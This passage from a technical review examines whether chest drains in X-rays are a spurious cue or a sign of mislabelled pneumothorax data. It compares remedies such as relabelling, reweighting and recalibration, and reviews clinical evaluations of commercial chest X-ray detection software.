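$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spurious}}^2}{\eta_{\text{real}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spurious}}^2}$$

of the weight, where the η² terms are the variances of the noise in each feature's relation to the label. If the real feature has three times the noise variance of the spurious one, it gets a quarter of the weight, and retraining the last layer then amplifies noise along with the signal. Waterbirds is a favourable case because the bird always matches its label, while the background sometimes doesn't. Chest X-rays may be much less favourable, with faint signs of disease and unreliable labels, although a drain that disagrees with the diagnosis in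 a quarter of the images is a noisy cue too.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on ISIC images of skin lesions in which only benign lesions had coloured patches. According to their heat maps, some neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. DFR kept some of these neurons, and correcting the final score can't separate the lesion signal from the patch signal either.

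Their accuracy figures also show how a change of cut-off can look like robustness. DFR raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94% to 78%. Before DFR, the network recognised 65% of cancers when the team pasted a patch onto them, almost the same as without one. The patches therefore hardly explain the missed cancers, and much of the gain probably came from classifying more lesions as malignant overall.

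### Knowing whether there is a drain

Post-hoc recalibration requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, because the two groups use different curves. With the prevalence formula, a cut-off of 0.5 on the corrected scores corresponds to 0.75 on the original scores for patients with a drain and 0.25 for the others. Menon, Rawat and Kumar had already proposed using validation data to choose a separate cut-off for each value of the cue in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (2021), with Waterbirds and photographs of faces as examples.

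If the drain label is wrong, the correction moves the score in the wrong direction. An untreated patient's score of 0.25 should rise to 0.5, but it would fall to 0.10 if a detector mistook a venous line for a drain. The CheXpert results can't show how often this would happen, because Kina and Petersen kept only the images on which their drain detector was most confident.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, avoid the problem by building the correction into training. If *f*<sub>y</sub>(*x*) is the network's output for diagnosis *y*, they calculate the training error from

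$$f_y(x) + \log P(y, a) ,$$

where *P*(*y*, *a*) is the share of training images with that diagnosis and cue. In Kina and Petersen's data, the added term would favour pneumothorax by log 3 whenever an image shows a drain, so the network would have to learn only the evidence beyond that. The hospital then uses *f* without the added term and doesn't need to know about the drain. A second, deliberately biased network estimates the cue during training, so the method needs no cue labels for individual images. Its largest reported gains, 6.0 and 4.6 percentage points, come from coloured digits and corrupted photographs.

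## Whether a trace of treatment is a spurious cue or a sign of the wrong label

A chest drain is good evidence of pneumothorax, because doctors usually put one in after finding air in the chest. Group-robust training, outlines and recalibration all treat the drain as a spurious cue. But if a dataset labels a patient with a drain "pneumothorax", a classifier that relies on the drain gets the right answer, so perhaps researchers should change the label instead of the network.

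### Evidence that arrives too late

The argument for calling the drain spurious is that patients don't yet have one when doctors most need the software. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe the drain as a by-product of care with no causal link to the diagnosis.

*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* calls this problem an "information leak", meaning that the training data contain information that would be missing when the model is applied, such as the start of antibiotics in data for predicting sepsis. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes a more obvious case, in which researchers have predicted outcomes of a hospital stay from diagnosis codes that hospitals finalise only after discharge. A code for brain death, for example, then helps to "predict" death in hospital.

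A discharge code doesn't exist yet when a doctor wants the prediction, so somebody is likely to notice the gap. An X-ray without a drain is a complete image, and a classifier can take the missing drain as a sign of health. Bayes' rule gives the size of that error. Let *Y* be the diagnosis, *L* the appearance of the lungs and *T* whether there is a drain. If *L* and *T* are independent within each diagnosis, the odds of pneumothorax are

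$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid L,T)}{P(Y=0\mid L,T)} = \frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}\cdot\frac{P(L\mid Y=1)}{P(L\mid Y=0)}\cdot\frac{P(T\mid Y=1)}{P(T\mid Y=0)} .$$

In the introduction's 1,000 imaginary X-rays, the presence of a drain multiplies the odds by 36, and its absence multiplies them by 0.2. In an emergency department where nobody has been treated yet, the absence of a drain is not evidence either way, so the second factor should be 1. A classifier that still uses 0.2 would give a patient a 17% probability when the appearance of the lungs alone justifies 50%.

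### The right answer to a poor question

The same formula supports the opposite conclusion. On the wards that supplied the training images, the last factor belongs in the calculation, and an ideal predictor of the dataset's label would use it. On this argument, the network works correctly, and the problem is the label, which covers both a patient who could die within hours and a patient whose lung expanded again two days ago.

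*Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* comes close to this position, although its author, Oakden-Rayner, also led the study that called the drain a spurious cue. In many of the images with drains, the lung did not look collapsed, probably because the treatment had worked. Oakden-Rayner accepts that a patient with a drain technically "has a pneumothorax", but asks what a model could learn from such labels except the appearance of drains.

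The timing argument and the label argument share most of their facts but differ over what counts as a fault. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) report that such differences are common in the field. Of the 65 papers on spurious correlations they coded, very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it held on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it could do harm.

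The drain meets some of these standards but not others. It is relevant to the recorded label, and it also works as a cue at other hospitals if their patients have already been treated. A radiologist would certainly notice it, but relying on it can harm untreated patients. Bell and Wang also point out that a correlation can be non-causal and still dependable. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so bright nights help to predict the tides.

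Papers on training methods tend to assume that a trace of treatment is a spurious cue. When Fel and colleagues had a language model choose features to suppress, they asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how far each feature was a spurious cue "rather than evidence of pneumothorax". The model gave a 9 to a feature that responded to a drain crossing the chest. The scale puts spurious cues and evidence of pneumothorax at opposite ends, but a drain can be both.

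### Label errors with and without a drain

The label argument depends on how often an image labelled "pneumothorax" shows no visible air around the lung. In 50 ChestX-ray14 images, Oakden-Rayner's 2019 review found that 90% of the labels were right overall and 60% were right in images without a drain. Each figure was the same under a lenient standard, which accepted any finding that could plausibly be there, and under a stricter one closer to normal clinical practice.

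If 80% of the 50 images had a drain, as in the dataset's pneumothorax images generally, these percentages correspond to about 39 correct labels out of 40 with a drain and 6 out of 10 without. With only ten images, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from 31% to 83%.

The figure of 39 out of 40 is hard to reconcile with the remark that lungs with drains often looked normal. Oakden-Rayner probably accepted the label for some patients because they had a drain, even though no air was visible. If so, the review found almost no errors in images with drains because it did not count an expanded lung as an error. The review does not report how many of the drained lungs had expanded, which we would need to know to assess the argument about the label.

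Such labels can arise when a report mentions the pneumothorax that the drain was for, or notes only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray. Patients in intensive care may have an X-ray every day. In ChestX-ray14, the 7% of patients with more than ten X-rays account for 45% of the images, so a single treated pneumothorax can lead to many positive labels.

A later audit found much worse labels. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two radiologists judge 20 images labelled as pneumothorax from each of two datasets. The radiologists agreed with 30% and 40% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR, and with 20% and 40% in CheXpert. With only 20 images per dataset, the confidence interval for the 40% figure runs from 22% to 61%. Rafferty and Rajan also did not separate images with drains from those without.

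The label errors in CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 also seem to have different sources. The audit covered six labels, and the radiologists disputed the label on 70 of the 120 CheXpert images. In 64 of these, the written report agreed with the radiologists, which suggests that the software had misread the report. In ChestX-ray14, the software reproduced the reports well, but the reports did not match the images. Only this second kind of error fits the explanation that a report still names a pneumothorax after the lung has expanded.

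*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) gives labels from both images and reports for the same 650 X-rays. Of the two people who looked at the images, one marked 5 pneumothoraces and the other 7, and 4 remained after the disagreements were resolved. Of the two who read the reports, one marked 7 and the other 8. The counts from the reports are higher, as expected if the label argument is right, but only by a few images.

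These audits don't establish the error rate among treated patients, but they show that wrong labels are common enough to matter. Wrong labels can lower accuracy on one subgroup even without a spurious cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday photographs. When they gave a quarter of the mountain pictures a random wrong label in training, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broader category that includes them fell only from 87% to 82%. In the same test on dolphins, accuracy fell less, from 78% to 73%.

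### Cases that strain both arguments

After putting in a drain, doctors take more X-rays to see whether the air is disappearing. All of these patients have a drain, and what matters is how much air is left. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) includes rules for extracting information about tubes from reports, one of which counts a drain as incorrectly placed if the report mentions air or fluid on the same side that is at least moderate in amount or has increased. To apply such a rule to an image, software has to recognise both the drain and the air. The label argument fits this case better, since software that ignored drains could not distinguish a failing drain from a new pneumothorax.

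A drain for fluid causes a false alarm because the network has learned to associate drains with pneumothorax and doesn't distinguish drains by their purpose. Neither a wrong label nor late information explains this error, since the patient is correctly labeled as having no pneumothorax and the drain is visible when the doctor uses the software.

Soon after removing a drain, doctors need to know whether air has come back. A classifier that takes a missing drain as a sign of health would be more likely to miss returning air, as the timing argument predicts. Researchers also form test groups from public labels that record only whether a drain is in the picture, so an X-ray taken an hour after removal is grouped with X-rays of patients who never had a drain. Some of the supposedly untreated pneumothoraces in published tests may be what was left after treatment.

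Ink is on the skin before the diagnosis, and the label for melanoma normally comes from a pathologist, so the label doesn't need correcting and the ink doesn't reveal later information. But a dermatologist who consults the software already knows what made the mole look worrying, and may count the same suspicion twice. In ISIC images, the odds of melanoma are about 2.2 times as high when there is a ruler beside the lesion. If the classifier includes that factor and the dermatologist then adjusts its answer for the same suspicion, the odds rise by a factor of 2.2 × 2.2, or about 4.8.

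A hospital's metal side marker carries information about its patients. At Mount Sinai, about a third of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, so a higher starting probability was reasonable. But a hospital can find out its own disease rate and use the prevalence formula to set the starting probability directly, so it doesn't need a network to infer the rate from the marker. At a new hospital, it is also unknown what disease rate the marker indicates.

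### Causal diagrams for treatment, suspicion and site

Causal diagrams show why one remedy won't suit all these cases. An arrow means that changing the thing on the left would change the thing on the right. For a chest drain, let *A*<sub>0</sub> be the air before treatment, *D* the drain, *A*<sub>1</sub> the air at the time of the X-ray, *X* the image and *Y* the label taken from the report:

$$A_0 \to D, \qquad A_0 \to A_1, \qquad D \to A_1, \qquad (A_1, D) \to X, \qquad (X, A_0) \to Y .$$

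The last arrow is there because a radiologist writes the report from both the image and what is already known about the patient, so an expanded lung can get a positive label.

For ink, the disease *M* affects the look of the lesion *L*, which affects the doctor's suspicion *S*, which leads to ink *K*. The pathologist's label depends on the disease:

$$M \to L \to S \to K, \qquad (L, K) \to X, \qquad M \to Y .$$

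For a hospital marker, something else, such as how ill patients are when they seek care (*U*), affects both which hospital *H* they go to and whether they have the disease:

$$U \to H, \qquad U \to M, \qquad (M, H) \to X, \qquad M \to Y .$$

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, developed a training method for the last kind of diagram. They assume that the diagnosis and the cue are correlated but that neither affects the other. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital marker but wrong for a chest drain, because air in the chest leads doctors to insert a drain, and the drain then removes the air.

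### What invariance would demand

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a precise meaning to the idea that a classifier should ignore a cue. Let *X*(*z*) be the image as it would have been if the cue had had the value *z*, with everything else that the cue doesn't affect left alone. The classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant if

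$$f\big(X(z)\big) = f\big(X(z')\big) \quad \text{for all } z, z' .$$

For ink, the comparison is between images of the same mole with and without a pen mark, as in the Heidelberg ink experiment. For a hospital, it is between X-rays of the same patient taken at that hospital and at another.

For a drain, the test can be read in two ways. In the first, somebody erases the drain from the picture and leaves the lungs as they are, which is a sensible test. In the second, the doctor never inserted the drain. The lung might then still be collapsed, so a classifier that passed would have to give the same score to a collapsed lung and an expanded one. Veitch and colleagues prove more generally that an invariant classifier discards every part of the image that the cue affects, even a part that would help prediction everywhere. With *D* → *A*<sub>1</sub> in the diagram, the air around the lung is such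 a part.

Researchers seldom have two versions of the same image, so Veitch and colleagues also derive conditions that can be checked on ordinary data. If the disease causes the image, an invariant classifier's scores must have the same distribution with and without the cue among patients with the same diagnosis:

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y .$$

If instead the image causes the label, and the label and cue share an outside cause, the scores must have the same distribution with and without the cue among all patients together. A classifier usually can't satisfy both conditions. In experiments on product reviews, training with the wrong condition made a model more sensitive to changes it should have ignored.

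Chest X-rays don't fit either case exactly. The disease affects the image, but text-mined labels come from a radiologist who looked at the image before naming the disease. Makar and colleagues treat the disease as the cause. Treating the image as the cause makes no sense for drains, because it would require the same average score for patients with and without a drain, even though pneumothorax is far more common in patients who have one.

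Even the better condition goes wrong if the label covers lungs that have expanded again. Suppose that every undrained patient with a pneumothorax label has visible air, but only half of the drained ones do. A classifier that looks only at the lungs gives a score *h* when it finds air and *l* when it doesn't. Equal averages with and without a drain require

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}l = h ,$$

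so *h* must equal *l*, and the classifier would have to give every patient the same score. The only way to meet the condition and still be useful is to raise the scores of expanded lungs that have a drain, which means using the drain. With this label, a penalty meant to remove the cue would encourage the network to rely on it.

This conflict disappears if the label records visible air, unless drained pneumothoraces are larger than undrained ones. The condition can also mislead in the other two diagrams. Doctors put ink beside harmless moles that look suspicious, so a classifier that sees only the lesion would still give those moles higher scores than other harmless moles. If one hospital's pneumonia cases are more severe, those patients should also score higher than pneumonia patients elsewhere. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information in situations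 like these. They leave the analyst to decide whether an association is spurious in a given application.

### Changing the label, the images or the weights

To compare the remedies on the imaginary X-rays, suppose that half of the 80 drained patients with a pneumothorax label have no visible air left, and that the labels are otherwise correct. The last column gives the best AUROC a rule could reach by looking only for a drain.

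| Training data | Positive | Negative | AUROC from the drain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report label | 100 | 900 | 0.89 |
| Label for visible air | 60 | 940 | 0.80 |
| Label for untreated pneumothorax | 20 | 980 | 0.55 |
| Images with drains left out | 20 | 880 | 0.50 |
| Report label, weighted by Makar and colleagues' formula | 100 | 900 | 0.50 |

Correcting the label to mean visible air helps surprisingly little, because most patients with air around the lung still have a drain and most others don't. The correction also requires someone to look at the images. For *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays*, two emergency physicians did this until they had confirmed 1,000 cases. Such a review removes expanded lungs from the positives but leaves the drains in the remaining images.

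A label for untreated pneumothorax matches what emergency doctors want to know. It also makes every patient with a drain a negative, so the drain becomes a cue for the negative class instead of the positive one. The 0.55 in the table comes from a rule that flags patients *without* a drain. A network trained on this label might miss a new collapse on the right in a patient who has a drain on the left. Whoever defines the label would also have to decide how to classify patients who have just had a drain removed.

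Leaving out all images with drains avoids that reversal, but it removes four fifths of the images with a pneumothorax label and makes the resulting classifier unsuitable for monitoring treatment. In ChestX-ray14, the labels that remain are also the least reliable. Exclusion therefore makes more sense if a radiologist also checks the remaining images. It is easier to justify for a test set, which needs far fewer images.

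The network could also report the drain and the air separately. A hospital could then send an urgent alert for air without a drain, and check whether the treatment is working when there is air with a drain. Suitable label schemes exist. *RadPRISM* (2026) has a separate entry for chest drains among its support devices, and PadChest, which Cheplygina and colleagues used for part of their tube annotations, includes labels for tubes as well as diseases. But the output for air can still depend on the drain, and training the network to detect drains may even make them easier to use as a cue.

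Robust training keeps the label and changes how much each image counts. Makar and colleagues give an image with diagnosis *y* and cue *v* the weight

$$u(y,v) = \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)} .$$

In the imaginary data, each image of a drained pneumothorax gets a weight of 0.125, and each image of an undrained one gets 4.5. Drains then appear in 10% of the weighted images with either diagnosis, and the prevalence of pneumothorax stays at 10%. Giving the four groups equal weight would change that prevalence. The method also adds a penalty if the network's features differ between patients with and without the cue.

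Makar and colleagues tested this on pneumonia in CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the cue. On a test set with no link between sex and pneumonia, ordinary training scored 0.62, weighting alone 0.69, and weighting with the penalty 0.75. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) reports a similar pattern on the same kind of task. Ordinary training did best on unchanged data but deteriorated quickly as the link changed. We can infer little about drains from these results, because pneumonia doesn't change a patient's sex.

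Weighting also can't correct wrong labels. If 40% of the undrained pneumothorax labels are wrong, as the 2019 review suggests, weighting raises those errors from 8% of all positive labels to 36%. The test can be misleading too. In this example, a perfect detector of visible air would score 0.75 on the drained patients, because half of them have no visible air. The drain rule would score 1.0 if none of the negatives had a drain. On such a test, training that stopped a network from using drains would appear to make it worse.

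### What would settle the dispute

Training a network on correct labels for visible air should greatly reduce its reliance on drains if the label is the main problem, but leave most of that reliance if the correlation is.

The SIIM-ACR dataset provides a partial test. Its positives all have outlined air, so an expanded lung with a drain is labelled negative. A network that Saab and colleagues trained on these labels in the ordinary way still had an AUROC of only 0.455 on misaligned cases. A network can evidently learn to rely on drains even when no expanded lungs are wrongly labelled positive.

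The label may still contribute. Kina and Petersen gave their CheXpert and SIIM-ACR training sets the same link between drain and diagnosis, yet the misaligned AUROC after ordinary training was 0.226 with CheXpert's report labels and 0.496 with SIIM-ACR's outlines. This difference is in the direction expected from the label argument, but the SIIM-ACR training set was more than three times as large, and some of its images had no drain label. The team also filtered the CheXpert images by detector confidence, which probably favoured conspicuous drains.

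A cleaner experiment would train four networks on the same X-rays, two with the report labels and two with a radiologist's labels for visible air. In each pair, one network would train on the unweighted images and the other on images weighted so that the drain doesn't predict the label. The test patients should be people X-rayed before any treatment, ideally with a CT scan to confirm small pneumothoraces that a frontal X-ray doesn't show. The label argument would be right about the main cause of the failures if better labels brought most of the improvement, and the timing argument would be right if the weighting did.

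Repeated X-rays of the same patients would provide the missing figure for label error. A radiologist could mark any remaining air in images taken before the drain went in, on each day it stayed in, and after it came out, then compare those marks with the report labels. ChestX-ray14 already contains suitable images, since 84% of its images come from patients with more than one X-ray.

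## Whether more robust models help in the clinic

A higher worst-group score on a benchmark helps patients only if the model also finds more untreated pneumothoraces at a threshold a hospital can accept, and doctors then treat those patients sooner or better than they otherwise would have. Many experiments on public datasets show benchmark gains. The evidence on detection at a working threshold comes from retrospective studies of commercial software, and only some of these studies separate patients with a chest drain from those without one. None of the clinical studies below compares a group-robust model with an ordinary one or follows patients to see whether their care improved.

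### A commercial model that also learned to label drains

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a chest X-ray program from the Australian company Annalise.ai that detects 124 findings, including chest drains. It seems to be the model that Saab and colleagues cite as having 127. The test set had 2,557 examinations from Australian clinics and MIMIC-CXR. Three chest radiologists labelled each one, with access to the patient's earlier and later images and any CT report. They distinguished simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, in which the heart and other structures in the middle of the chest have shifted away from the affected side.

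| | Cases | Cases without a drain | AUROC, all images | AUROC, images without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pneumothorax | 166 | 65 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Tension pneumothorax | 49 | 39 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

For the last column, the team removed every image with a drain, whether or not it showed a pneumothorax. The program's result there shows that it separated untreated pneumothoraces from other drain-free X-rays very well, which is the comparison that matters most in an emergency department. Networks trained on public datasets mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on patients without drains.

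The study provides less evidence about false alarms. According to its counts, 61% of the simple pneumothoraces had a drain, as did 7% of the other examinations. Only 3% of all pairs match an undrained pneumothorax with a drained negative. Even if the program ranked those pairs at chance, it could have reached 0.981 overall, provided it made no mistakes on the other pairs that involve a drain. Drains placed for fluid might therefore cause false alarms for a collapsed lung without noticeably lowering these scores. The paper also reports only AUROCs, although the program gives yes-or-no answers, so we don't know how many of the 65 undrained cases it would have flagged.

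Nine of the eleven authors worked for Annalise.ai or were on secondment there, and the company funded the study. One of the other two was Oakden-Rayner, who had led the 2020 study of hidden stratification. The test images came from the same population as the training images, which usually raises a model's measured performance.

Finer labels may explain the good result, but showing that would have required training a second network on the same images with only a pneumothorax label. Having plenty of well-labelled images might have been enough without the finer labels, since a network that reliably detects the edge of the lung gains little from using the drain as a cue. Seah and colleagues do offer some circumstantial evidence that finer labels helped. Of the four subgroups they tested, only patients X-rayed lying down or half-sitting had no label of their own in training, and the AUROC for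 simple pneumothorax fell most in that subgroup, to 0.968. But the team acknowledges that air is also harder to see in patients who are lying down.

In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) used the same test set to test a later version of the program on central venous catheters, feeding tubes and breathing tubes, but not chest drains. The program detected all three kinds of device with AUROCs above 0.99. It did less well at judging whether a device was in the right place, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91 among patients who had one.

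The program failed to flag ten badly placed breathing tubes, and all ten patients also had a feeding tube or an endoscope in the gullet. Tang and colleagues suspect hidden stratification here too. But many ventilated patients have a feeding tube, so ten out of ten may be less striking than it sounds. The program detects devices almost perfectly, so it has the information it would need to use them as cues for disease, though this doesn't show whether it does.

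### Sensitivity at the threshold in use

The University of Tokyo Hospital has used Fujifilm's CXR-AID, which highlights suspicious areas on chest X-rays, since April 2023. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested it on emergency and intensive care patients from the following two years. Each patient had an X-ray lying down within six hours of a CT scan, which showed whether there really was air around the lung (a pneumothorax). The team counted each side of the chest separately, giving 114 sides with a pneumothorax and 340 without.

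CXR-AID found 76 of the 114 pneumothoraces. It found 34 of the 50 with a drain (68%) and 42 of the 64 without one (66%). A program that relied heavily on drains should show a larger gap. But with so few cases, the true sensitivity could be about 20 points higher with a drain than without one, or 15 points lower. The comparison also doesn't adjust for size. Drains remove air, so the drained pneumothoraces may have been smaller and harder to see. If so, equal sensitivity could mean that the drains helped the program find them.

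The size of the pneumothorax affected CXR-AID's sensitivity much more than the presence of a drain did. After adjusting for repeated scans of the same patients, Nakamura and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 97% for pneumothoraces more than 35 mm deep on CT and 45% for smaller ones. Doctors can often observe the smaller ones without inserting a drain, so many of the misses may have had little effect on treatment. Of CXR-AID's 19 false alarms, ten came from skin folds and two from external medical devices. Chest drains are not among the listed causes.

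*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested another product, hChestXR, at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. At the manufacturer's threshold, it flagged 19 of 21 pneumothoraces (90%) with a specificity of 98%. Only about 2% of the patients had a pneumothorax, so there was still roughly one false alarm for every correct one.

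This 90% is higher than the figure from Tokyo partly because Basar and colleagues counted a pneumothorax only if radiologists could also see it on the X-ray, whereas the Tokyo team counted every one that CT showed. Twenty-one cases are too few for a useful comparison of patients with and without drains.

### Comparisons with doctors

In the Munich emergency X-rays, none of which showed a drain, CheXNet did worse on pneumothorax than trainee doctors, even those from outside radiology. A general drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't seem to explain this, because Rudolph and colleagues found that CheXNet's emergency scores for fluid, consolidation, infiltration, pneumonia and nodules were at least as high as in the original CheXNet paper. For nodules suspicious enough to need a CT scan, it scored 0.85, about the same as the trainee radiologists.

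Only pneumothorax and masses scored lower than in the original paper. We would expect the fall for pneumothorax if the network had learned to use drains as a cue, but drains can't easily explain the fall for masses. The comparison also puts the software at some disadvantage, because each group of trainees pooled the judgements of three people.

These trainees worked without software. In Tokyo, six intensive care doctors judged each X-ray first on their own and then with CXR-AID's heat map.

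| | Alone | With CXR-AID |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees, sensitivity | 46.8% | 57.3% |
| Trainees, sensitivity for large pneumothoraces | 71.4% | 88.9% |
| Specialists, sensitivity | 65.6% | 68.0% |
| Specialists, sensitivity for large pneumothoraces | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Specialists, specificity | 90.9% | 95.6% |

The gains in both trainee rows and in the specialists' specificity were statistically significant, but the specialists' gains in sensitivity were not. These results are better evidence of usefulness than the program's own accuracy, because they measure what doctors conclude. However, the test conditions differed from clinical practice. The doctors had no clinical information, and their sets of X-rays contained more pneumothoraces than usual. The published gains also combine patients with and without drains, so some of the extra cases trainees found may already have been under treatment.

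### Pneumothoraces that the records did not predict

*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* looks at a related group, patients whose history gave little reason to expect the diagnosis. For each X-ray in MIMIC-CXR, the team collected the discharge summaries from the patient's earlier hospital stays. They trained classifiers to predict from this text alone what the new X-ray would show. For pneumothorax, the classifier used in the main analysis had an AUROC of 0.71. In a simpler classifier based on word counts, the most useful words included "tube", "pigtail" (a kind of drain) and "spontaneous", so the prediction partly reflects earlier treatment for the same problem.

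The team then trained a DenseNet-121 on the images, grouped the test images by the risk predicted from the text, and evaluated the network on each group. The last two columns use one threshold for all groups, set to give 95% specificity overall.

| Risk according to earlier records | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.862 | 26.8% | 97.4% |
| Middle half | 0.880 | 43.4% | 96.8% |
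| Highest quarter | 0.842 | 60.1% | 88.6% |

At the common threshold, the network found 27% of the unexpected pneumothoraces (confidence interval 12% to 43%) and 60% of the expected ones. The AUROC doesn't reveal this gap. It was slightly higher in the lowest quarter than in the highest, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The network tends to give higher scores to patients with a suggestive history, whether or not they have a pneumothorax now. It may be picking up scars, surgical clips or drains, but the study has no labels that would show which.

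The team also paired each pneumothorax with a negative image of almost the same predicted risk, so that history could no longer help. The AUROC dropped from 0.879 to 0.722. This drop may overstate how much the network relied on inferring the patient's history, because the pairing also replaces ordinary negatives with high-risk ones, whose lungs may be harder to read. When the team instead reweighted the images to make risk and diagnosis independent, the AUROC dropped only to 0.857. I therefore think difficult negatives caused most of the larger drop.

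Everyone in this study had been in hospital before, so the data include no previously healthy people who arrive with a first collapsed lung. Such patients are among those whom emergency software should help most.

### The price of a lower threshold

A hospital can catch more untreated cases by lowering the threshold, without retraining the model. Suppose that software moves every X-ray it flags to the top of the radiologists' queue, and that 100 of 10,000 emergency patients without drains have a pneumothorax. The lowest-risk quarter in the table above can stand in for these patients, although some people in that quarter may have had drains.

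At the common threshold, the network would find 27 of the 100 and raise 257 false alarms. If the hospital lowered the threshold until specificity in this group fell to 95%, sensitivity would rise to 42.6%. The network would then find 43 cases and raise 495 false alarms. If π is the share of patients with a pneumothorax, the price of each extra case is

$$\frac{\text{extra false alarms}}{\text{extra cases found}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{specificity lost}}{\text{sensitivity gained}} = 99\cdot\frac{0.024}{0.158}\approx 15 .$$

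The answer depends heavily on the prevalence π. If one patient in 500 had a pneumothorax, instead of one in 100, there would be 76 false alarms for each extra case detected.

*Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* gives the sensitivity and specificity of the commercial program AI-Rad Companion at five cut-offs on its confidence score. Applying these figures to the same 10,000 patients produces the following results.

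| Cut-off | Pneumothoraces found, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 99 |
| 9 or more | 40 | 198 |
| 8 or more | 50 | 297 |
| 7 or more | 60 | 297 |
| 6 or more | 70 | 495 |

Going from the strictest cut-off to the most lenient finds 40 more cases and adds 396 false alarms, or about ten false alarms per extra case. These numbers are rough. Sensitivity moves in steps of ten points, which suggests that the study had only about ten pneumothoraces, and one step appears to add no false alarms only because the published specificities are rounded. The numbers also don't separate patients with drains, so the program might find fewer untreated cases than the table implies.

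Whether 15 false alarms per extra case is too many depends on what an alarm does. In a sorted queue, the lower threshold would move about five X-rays in every hundred to the top instead of three. Radiologists would still read every X-ray, but the rest, including the 57 pneumothoraces that the network still misses, would wait slightly longer. If each alarm interrupted a doctor instead, doctors might soon learn to ignore the alarms at this threshold.

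A more robust model has to improve on this trade-off. If group-robust training finds more untreated cases only because the model flags more patients, the hospital could get the same result by lowering the threshold. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain, recalibrating scores by drain status only moves the threshold. A real improvement would be to find 43 cases with 257 false alarms. Researchers could test for this by comparing sensitivity at a fixed number of false alarms among patients without drains. Worst-group accuracy doesn't make that comparison.

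### Corrections at another hospital

A model that passes such a test at one hospital may fail it at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, using ordinary training and five alternatives that included resampling, Group DRO and adversarial training. They tested the models on five other X-ray collections. For each diagnosis, they measured how much the share of missed cases differed between groups based on age, sex and race, rather than on drains or hospital markers.

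On MIMIC-CXR itself, the share of enlarged hearts that a model with ordinary training missed differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Group DRO and adversarial training closed that gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

The other collections gave mixed results. For fluid around the lungs, models with a small gap between age groups on MIMIC-CXR also had a small gap elsewhere (correlation 0.98). For pneumothorax, with groups defined by sex and race together, the correlation was −0.50, so models that looked fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on new data. Of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, five had a negative correlation and three a weak positive one. But overall AUROC carried over well, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would probably not notice the problem.

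Yang and colleagues found that when developers can't test at the new hospital, choosing the model whose features reveal least about the patient's age, sex or race works better than choosing the one with the smallest performance gap between groups on the original data. Adversarial training, which removes such information, gave the smallest gaps on average at other hospitals. But the team chose a new decision threshold for each dataset, which a hospital can do only if it has its own labelled images. Results could differ with a threshold fixed before the model is delivered. A gap can also shrink because the model gets worse for the group it previously performed better on.

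A correction for drains might transfer to other hospitals better than one for race or sex. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the cue and its link with the disease should be fairly similar across hospitals. This is a guess, because the study had no drain labels.

### From detection to care

Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, did not require developers to validate clinical AI models at outside hospitals and relied on the developers' own assessments. They recommend that hospitals monitor a model's performance, overall and by group, for as long as it is in use. For drains, the Tokyo study comes closest to such a check on a product already in use. None of these studies examines hospital markers or ink, though the Heidelberg ink experiment used a commercial classifier.

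Seah and colleagues call for prospective studies, in which researchers decide what to measure before the patients arrive. One option is to run an ordinary and a robust model on every emergency X-ray without showing doctors the results, set thresholds that give both models the same number of false alarms, and see which finds more untreated pneumothoraces. If each model were tested on a separate group of patients, a trial would need about 135 pneumothoraces per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 27% to 43%. At one pneumothorax per 100 patients, that is about 13,500 X-rays per group. Running both models on the same patients would probably require fewer X-rays.

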